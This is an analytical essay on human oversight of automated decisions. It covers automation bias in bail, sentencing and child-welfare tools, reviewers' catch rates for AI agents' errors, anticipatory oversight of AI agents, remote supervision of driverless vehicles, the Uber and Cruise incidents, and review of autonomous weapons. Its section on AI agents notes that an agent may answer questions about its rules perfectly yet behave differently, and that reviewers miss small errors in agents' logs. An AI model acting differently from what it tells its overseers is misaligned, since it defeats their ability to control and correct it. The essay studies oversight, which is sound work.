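In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Courts see what released defendants do but not what detained defendants would have done, so the researchers developed statistical methods to account for the missing outcomes. The study covered a single US city, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic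 Research, so the 90% may not hold elsewhere. The variation among judges matters as much as the average, because with enough data a court could identify the judges whose overrides improve on the algorithm.

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, find that judges changed their sentencing in response, but that the scores brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges also kept much of their discretion. In Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft, fewer than half of the offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion avoided jail or prison.

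Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, who get high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration, relative to older defendants, by 4 percentage points, but would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed its recommendations. If the only goal is to prevent reoffending, these overrides were mistakes. A judge who considers a 19-year-old less culpable than a 40-year-old would disagree, and a long legal tradition supports that view. Someone has to decide what counts as a wrong output before anyone can calculate *h* and *f*.

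That defence does not justify everything judges did with their discretion. In the Virginia courts where the scores had the most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Green cites similar findings on pretrial detention elsewhere in the United States, where judges also often overrode recommendations to release people.

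Police have sometimes trusted facial recognition too much. According to research that Green cites, London officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

The best-known case of people catching a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the screeners overrode many of the erroneous scores the tool displayed. Green acknowledges this, as does Walter (2023) in *Human Oversight Done Right*. A likely reason is that the screeners had other information about the family to compare with the score.

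### Newer experiments

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. The systems tested are now old, but if the pattern holds, human overrides will do more harm as software becomes better than its reviewers.

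Later experiments give more detail about which mistakes people miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand to imitate errors that language models make. The workers caught 82% of the simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that emissions from electricity can be counted in two ways, and only 21% of workers accepted it. So *h* and *f* depend on the mistake as well as on the person, and an agency that tested its caseworkers only with swapped digits would overestimate how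 many mistakes they catch.

AI agents produce longer and less familiar work for reviewers to check. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with a team of AI agents that planned and analysed X-ray measurements. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. These figures understate a reviewer's true catch rate, because the agents caught many errors themselves. The agents tended to diagnose problems through code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. For example, the human noticed that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid although the minimum step was set to 0.01 mm.

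Better displays don't necessarily make people more accurate at catching a machine's mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read the usual log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A manager who judged the new display by speed or staff feedback could wrongly conclude that it had made staff more accurate.

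These studies may be testing the wrong people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online task marketplace, who had no stake in the outcome. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

A weaker effect can still do harm, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and classed each estimate as above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 wrong switches amount to an automation bias rate of about 7%, and because they outnumbered the corrections, the experts would have done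 slightly better on this measure without the advice.

AI can also help people check decisions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. It raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, cut their reviewing time by over a quarter, and reduced their errors about the debtor's address by 48%. Address errors matter because someone who never received the papers can't respond to them. These gains are relative to unaided reviewers. For oversight, the important question is whether reviewers using the assistant also do better than the assistant alone.

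### What makes reviewers better or worse

Rare errors raise the ratio that a reviewer must achieve, and they may also lower *h*, because someone who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect that came from the more experienced recruiters. In a short session, Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people handled the next seven. Ten tables may be too few to make anyone less watchful. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) reports research in which people came to rely on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Loss of skill through disuse would make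 this worse over the years, while planting known errors in the queue might counteract it.

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort by requiring half of their workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors (a lower *h*) but also spoiled fewer correct figures (a lower *f*). Their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% in the raw comparison, with no clear difference after statistical controls). When errors are rare, the extra step can reduce the total number of mistakes, but it also makes a caseworker less likely to catch an error in Joan's case.

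Taking more time seems to help. The crowdworkers who spent longest on the task missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also objected to more correct figures. In the tumour-cell study, time pressure left the rate of automation bias at about 7% but made the experts' estimates worse when the bias occurred. Spatola argues that productivity targets and habit can make it rational for an employee to defer to the machine. This is plausible, but the argument comes from a commentary, and none of the experiments here reproduces the workload of a caseworker who has already reviewed about 140 files that day.

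Explanations have helped people catch mistakes less than hoped. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, including wrong ones, and another in which people who saw how a model worked found its errors harder to detect. The Joint Research Centre's participants had a grade for every characteristic but did no better as a result. According to Spatola, explanations reduce over-reliance when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to make that effort. Joan's caseworker might benefit from the explanation "account in use on another claim", since the caseworker could check it with one phone call.

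Feedback looks more promising. Walter and two co-authors found in an online experiment that a simple explanation helped more people recognise a biased algorithm but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both recognition and decisions. The Joint Research Centre's interviewees wanted this kind of information, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. But in many jobs, people learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but not which of the people it turned away would have repaid.

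Small bonuses don't seem to make people more accurate. Beck and colleagues offered the most accurate tenth of their workers an extra £0.75 on top of £1.95, but accuracy did not improve. Perhaps the bonus was too small, or the workers were already doing their best.

Career incentives are probably stronger than automation bias. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame if things went wrong. Virginia's risk tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political cover. A warning about automation bias would not address this motive, because a judge who follows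 the machine to avoid blame isn't overlooking anything.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. Crowdworkers who were sceptical of AI rejected more correct figures than enthusiasts did, but they caught more errors and were more accurate overall. However, more than half of the suggestions they judged were wrong. If only one in a hundred were wrong, the same scepticism could do more harm than good.

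### Testing oversight before deployment

Because so much depends on the setting, Walter proposed in 2023 that the EU AI Act require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. The simplest test compares outcomes under human oversight with those the software would have produced alone. Walter would also use the test to find out whether feedback helps. If oversight did not prevent harm in a particular use, Walter proposed that the law limit or prohibit reliance on it there. The final Act contains no such requirement.

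One objection is that a trial may be too small to show whether reviewers help. Suppose Joan's agency tests its reviewers on 500 cases, with the error rates from the start of this section. Only 25 outputs are wrong, and the reviewers catch 10 of them, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. The reviewers also change about 14 correct outputs to wrong ones, and 10 and 14 are too close to tell whether they do more harm than good. The agency could plant extra errors to get an answer sooner, but the queue would then differ from the real one, and staff might be more alert. The agency would also need to know the right answer in every case.

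Trial results also go out of date. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. People can come to rely on a system more or less over time. Virginia's judges, for example, appeared to use the risk scores less. A single trial before launch would miss a change either way, so the agency would have to repeat it.

What an agency should do after a failed test is more controversial. Walter would have it stop relying on reviewers who make things worse, while Green would have it keep the algorithm out of the decision. Green says that simply dropping human oversight would be a mistake too, although Walter describes Green as wanting to abandon it altogether. Walter's rule is reasonable for software that performs well alone, but Green's is the safer default when the software needs correcting and the reviewers can't do it.

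### Setting limits for AI agents in advance

Both proposals assume that there is a decision to review, but an AI agent may take hundreds of small actions, none important enough to count as one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She loses the benefit of the agent if she approves every item, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may not discover a breach of confidentiality until after the message has gone out.

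Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent do more of the work beforehand. She writes what they call a normative agenda, a structured set of rules, constraints and values, plus conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. She might forbid it to mention unpublished results and require it to ask before it turns down a journalist. The agent acts within those limits, and afterwards she inspects the logs and the reasons it recorded, and revises the agenda. The proposal is based on an older account of how people supervise automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. Monitoring is the part that people do worst over long periods, so the proposal shifts effort to the planning before and the learning after.

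Having the agent refer selected cases to her would also lower the ratio she must achieve. If 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, but 20% of those it refers are, the ratio for the referred cases falls from 99 to 4. However, she won't see the errors the agent fails to refer, at least until she reads the logs.

Baum and colleagues discuss two objections, moral luck and the illusion of control. They hold the person who set the agenda answerable for what the agent does, even if she isn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. The first objection is that two people could write equally careful agendas and only one of them have it end in disaster. The second is that a detailed agenda may make the person who wrote it feel in control of an agent that has misread it. A manager who delegates to a human assistant can ask whether he sees why something matters and correct him if his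 answer is off, but an AI agent may give a perfect answer and still behave differently.

Anticipatory oversight can fail if the user leaves out a rule, the system translates a rule badly, the agent doesn't comply, or the user misses the violation afterwards. Catching a violation depends on finding small, consequential errors in a long log. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did this poorly even when it was their whole task. Anticipatory oversight therefore needs its own trial, comparing how many harmful actions get through when the same agents run with and without an agenda.

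## Who supervises robots, driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons?

If Joan's agency wrongly refuses her claim, it can still pay her later, but a machine that moves can injure someone within a second or two of making a mistake, and no review will undo the injury. A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so if a supervisor takes three seconds to notice a hazard, understand it and reach for the brake, the car travels about 60 metres before it begins to slow.

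The supervisor may also be far away. Remote workers see only a slightly delayed camera feed, and they lose it if the connection drops. A driverless vehicle therefore has to be able to reach a safe state, called a minimal risk condition, without help. This usually means pulling over and stopping, but a car that stops in front of a fire engine creates a new danger.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows how little a remote worker can do in an emergency. A driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, was travelling at 17 mph when it hit a pedestrian, a student who reported minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, the car braked and stopped almost immediately. A remote worker in Michigan acted only after the collision, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb.

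### The jobs and their legal powers

A safety driver sits in a test vehicle, watches the road and takes over when the software fails. Fully driverless fleets have no safety driver, but most have remote assistants, who answer queries sent by the software or suggest a route while the software keeps driving. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes the vehicle from a distance.

Companies distinguish between assisting a vehicle remotely and driving it. Waymo says its assistants give advice but do not "control, steer, or drive" its cars, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said its staff cannot drive them remotely, according to the letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.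 Tesla's staff can drive its vehicles remotely at up to 10 mph.

The difference also determines what the law requires of the worker. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, approved on 28 April 2026, that set training and qualification standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The original proposal would have required both to get a dedicated permit, but the final version requires one only for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Remote assistants need an ordinary driving licence.

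Germany created a separate legal role, the technical supervisor. JD Supra's *German federal council clears the way* describes a natural person who can deactivate the autonomous driving function and release alternative manoeuvres. Under the section of the Road Traffic Act that Fischer (2025) quotes, a car that can continue only by breaking traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, must stop safely on its own and propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor. The supervisor is therefore in the loop for that manoeuvre and on the loop for the rest of the journey. The German ordinance of 2022 set demanding qualifications for the job, requiring a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or automotive engineering.

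In Germany, a technical supervisor does not drive the vehicle. *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a set of slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, lists "no remote driving" among the scheme's features. A separate regulation has allowed remote driving since December 2025, and it treats the person in the control centre as the driver. Bird & Bird's *Germany* points out that this makes some of a driver's duties impossible to perform. German drivers must put out a warning triangle after a breakdown and wait at the scene of an accident, which a remote driver cannot do.

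Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the licensed operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with no person in charge on board. To get the licence, the company must show good repute, sound finances and competence. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Giving the duty to a company is sensible because it has more money and more control over working conditions than the person at the screen. But the company's licence doesn't establish that the person on shift is competent, and the Act leaves much of that detail to regulations.

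| Role | Powers | Legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Can take over the vehicle from inside | Ordinary driving licence (Arizona, 2018) |
| Remote assistant | Can advise; the software keeps driving | Training and a driving licence (California) |
| Remote driver | Can steer and brake from a distance | Training and a permit (California); a driver's duties (Germany) |
| Technical supervisor | Can release a proposed manoeuvre or deactivate the driving function | Natural person with a technical qualification (Germany) |
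| Licensed operator | Runs the monitoring and response | Company with good repute, sound finances and competence (UK) |

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to what it calls autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless trucks in a warehouse. Where relevant, the manufacturer must build in a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely. The only remote commands it may allow are to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only while the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras, and while the machine's protective devices are operating. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and warn of any danger that requires intervention. The machine must not run while the supervisory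 function is off.

These requirements are more concrete than Article 14 of the AI Act, and an inspector could test most of them in an afternoon. But they cover only the machine and don't limit how many machines one person may supervise, so a warehouse could meet all of them and still assign sixty robots to one worker.

### What happened in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that filmed the driver.

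| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
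| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

So the sensors detected Herzberg in time. The software lost track of her because it discarded an object's movement history whenever it reclassified the object. As she walked steadily across the road, it kept treating her as something that had just appeared. It also did not allow for pedestrians trying to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's training course prepared drivers for that.

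Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the driver could take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the braking it was allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the software was designed not to brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking in autonomous mode because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent track test the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed a great deal.

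That left Vasquez as the only protection. While the car was moving on public roads, she had looked down towards the centre console 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records showed her account streaming a television programme throughout the trip. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. Vasquez told investigators that she was looking at the car's tablet, although the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging app on a company phone, and that the television programme was playing on another phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

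Uber could have noticed Vasquez's habits, because a camera filmed every driver. Company policy made phone use at the wheel a firing offence, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 drivers using phones, of whom Uber fired nine and retrained nine. That is a high number out of a few hundred drivers, given how rarely supervisors checked. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's videos, and she had received an award for her overall performance the previous quarter.

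About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars. That person's main job was to record unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet had made this easier, and using one employee per car let the company run more cars. But the second employee had also helped keep watch and, as the NTSB observed, had been a reminder to the driver of her duties.

The crash fits the problem of rare errors from the experiments in the previous section. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode and had little reason to expect trouble on the next lap. The investigators discussed monitoring automation for failures and wrote that "humans are very poor at this task". They named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes they listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency,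 as well as Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk.

When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera gave a warning and sent a report to a supervisor. The supervisors who checked on drivers had rarely opened the recordings before, but now they learned of inattention within the same shift.

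### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to bring criminal charges against Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court, according to Newsday. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

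Elish (2019) opens *Moral Crumple Zones* with this case. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over how the technology behaved absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology. Elish stresses that nobody has to plan this, because reporters and investigators naturally start with whoever was closest to the controls.

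Her example from before driverless cars is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which looked full, so they concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the pipe trouble that set off the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

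Tempe is a less clear case than Three Mile Island. The plant's operators made a reasonable inference from a misleading gauge, while Vasquez had a working brake pedal, a clear view of the road and enough time. She had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and she would have had epistemic access if she had looked up. It is hard to say that she bore no responsibility, and Elish's definition, which refers to limited control, does not quite fit her.

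The term "moral crumple zone" still describes how the blame was shared out. Three things would probably have prevented the death or made the crash much less severe: an attentive driver, Volvo's emergency braking, and software that remembered where Herzberg had just been. Uber alone controlled the braking and the software, and it could have done far more about the driver's attention by watching its own videos. Only the driver got a criminal record. Besides the complaint about fairness, there is a practical objection to moral crumple zones, because a company that expects the law to work this way has less reason to pay for a second employee.

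### How many vehicles can one person help?

Remote assistance replaces a bored driver in each vehicle with one assistant shared by many vehicles. Whether that works depends heavily on how many vehicles each assistant serves and how much help they need. Suppose one assistant serves 40 vehicles, and each needs 90 seconds of help every two hours. The assistant then has 40 × 90 = 3,600 seconds of work in every 7,200, and is busy half the time. A manager might conclude that the assistant has plenty of spare capacity.

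But vehicles don't take turns. In the simplest queue model, requests arrive at random and the time needed for each varies around its average. If *u* is the share of time the assistant is busy and *s* is the average length of a request, the average wait before help begins is

*W* = *us* / (1 − *u*).

With *u* = 0.5 and *s* = 90 seconds, the average wait *W* is 90 seconds. About half of the vehicles get help at once, and the rest wait three minutes on average. Across all stopped vehicles, the average stop, including the help itself, also lasts three minutes. As the workload rises further, the wait grows much faster than the workload.

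| Each vehicle needs help every | Assistant is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 67% | 3 minutes |
| 75 minutes | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 65 minutes | 92% | 18 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 100% | Keeps growing |

Between the first row and the fourth, the workload less than doubles but the wait becomes twelve times as long. (The model slightly exaggerates the worst rows, since a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If every request took exactly 90 seconds, the waits would be half as long.)

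Companies can avoid most of this by pooling their staff. If ten assistants share 400 vehicles, there are still 40 vehicles per assistant, but the average wait falls to less than a second because all ten assistants are rarely busy at once. But pooling works only while the vehicles need help independently. If a power cut leaves all 400 needing help at once, the average wait is about 29 minutes, almost exactly what it would be with one assistant and 40 vehicles.

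Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, which is close to the ratio in the example. The number of vehicles on the road per assistant is lower, since some are always parked or charging. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, said in 2023 that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles and that its cars received help 2–4% of the time. Those figures imply that its assistants were busy between 30% and 80% of the time, a wide range in the table above.

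On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, assistants took longer to reply, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

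Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself, and staff had to fetch the remaining cars. First responders moved two cars by hand. Waymo cautions that many of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates how often a car was stuck waiting for an assistant. Even so, the queue model predicts the main failure. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once and 70 assistants had stopped helping cars in every other city to answer them, each assistant would have had about 12 requests, and most cars would have met another dark traffic signal a few streets later.

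Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of requests that cars send to staff. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals jump. This is probably more efficient than hiring enough staff for the worst night of the year, but it only covers a kind of emergency that Waymo has already had. An earthquake or a phone network failure could produce a surge of different requests.

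An early version of California's SB 1246 took a blunter approach, requiring at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Under the example's assumptions, such a worker would be busy less than 4% of the time. If all three vehicles called at once, the last would wait about three minutes. Waymo would need about 1,000 people on duty if its whole fleet were running. A later version, in CalMatters' *SB 1246*, instead requires enough communications capacity to support the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Capacity costs less than staff, but it doesn't help a stopped car if no worker is free to answer.

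Other rules deal with driverless cars that obstruct emergency services. Since July 2026, Californian officials have been able to order the cars out of an emergency area, and the company must get them to leave or detour within two minutes, according to *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Fox 11 Los Angeles). *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reports that Texas responded to similar obstructions by requiring licences and emergency response plans. California's SB 1246, as sent to the governor, would add penalties when a vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* (Senator Cortese's office).

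### What regulators know about remote staff

To apply the queue model to a real fleet, a regulator needs to know how often vehicles request help. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies for this figure, and none would give it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports their other answers and notes that no federal standards govern remote assistance.

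Waymo's published numbers put an upper limit on how much help the average ride gets from its assistants. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the company provides over 400,000 rides in that time. If each assistant helps one car at a time, the average ride gets at most about 1.8 minutes of help, even if nobody takes a break. The real figure is presumably much lower, and these numbers aren't enough to determine whether help comes in rare long sessions or frequent short ones.

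State regulators receive a little more information. California's utilities commission requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In the example above, about half of all requests would qualify. Waymo treats these reports as confidential and released the December figures as an exception. It also objects that only an expert review of each stop can show whether the help was really needed. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but it would be easier to assess if outsiders could see the data.

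Markey's office reports that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and that they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Messages between them and the cars take 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. Other companies reported average delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500.

These delays matter for remote driving, which research cited by the senator's office suggests can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds. A car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph moves about 1.3 metres in that time. The delays matter much less for a stationary car waiting for advice. A 90-second queue is 360 times as long as the delay to Manila, yet the companies answered questions about the delays and withheld the numbers that determine the queue. The location rule in the final version of SB 1246 has a similar gap. It requires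 remote *drivers* to be in the United States and hold an American licence, so it does not cover Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who only assist.

The companies also told the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on this. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff ask whether the assistant had an American licence. But the assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing seems not to have been the problem.

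The incident is a better argument for examining how the car asks people questions. The car had already stopped and had some evidence that the bus was loading children, but one mistaken answer from a person was enough to override it. Under the German procedure, the car proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to release it, which at least makes clear what will happen next. The procedure would still fail if the supervisor misread the scene.

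Regulators usually learn about such events from the company involved, and the Cruise case shows the weakness of that arrangement. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make it safe. This dragged her about 20 feet and made her injuries worse.

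Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that Cruise had shown them the video only up to the first stop, and that the department learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the full recording and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, found that employees had meant to play the video without explaining it, but that a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the meeting, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

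The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise in 2024 because the company's crash reports had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. By the end of that year, General Motors had stopped funding the taxi service.

Two agencies discovered the omission by comparing what they knew. If Cruise had dealt with only one regulator, the incomplete account might have gone uncorrected for much longer. In Tempe, investigators could check the driver's story against streaming records that police had obtained from outside companies. Anyone reviewing a remote assistant's mistake has few such outside records, since the vehicle company usually holds the video, the messages and the staffing rota.

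### Autonomous weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons relies on review before use. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) requires such systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

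Everyone who conducts this senior review works for the department that wants the weapon. The directive also exempts some weapons from the review, including systems that engage only targets chosen by an operator and certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks, such as a volley of missiles. The exemption for defensive systems is understandable because shooting at a missile raises fewer moral problems than shooting at a person, but the supervisors of these systems have the least time to step in.

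No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to produce a text. The conference did not decide whether the result will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

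## Who checks automated decisions inside government?

The officials who approve an automated system usually work for the organisation that wants it, which is a weakness in civilian agencies as well as in the Pentagon's weapons reviews. Other bodies can check these officials, but their powers differ greatly.

| Post or body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Run the agency's approval process | Also has to promote AI |
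| Governance board | Bring legal, privacy, budget and programme staff together | Works only if senior officials convene it |
| Inspector general | Read internal files and report to the legislature | In the US, the president can dismiss most of them |
| Ombudsman | Investigate complaints and recommend remedies | Usually cannot compel an agency to follow them |
| National audit office | Compare agencies and report to the legislature | Needs agencies to hand over records |
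| Tribunal or court | Overturn a decision | Sees only the cases people bring |
| Legislature | Change the law or the budget | Often learns of a problem late |

All of them benefit from an inventory of the AI systems an agency uses, because they can't check a system they don't know about.

### Approvals and waivers under M-25-21

The main American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memo M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that sets management rules for federal agencies. The memo's strictest safeguards cover only "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as someone's rights, safety, job, credit or access to government services.

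A system stays in this category even if a human makes the final decision, but the words "a principal basis" might exclude some systems. If Joan's agency were American, it could argue that the score only puts her claim on hold and that the caseworker decides it from the bank statement. Joan could answer that she would already have the money if the score had not held up her claim.

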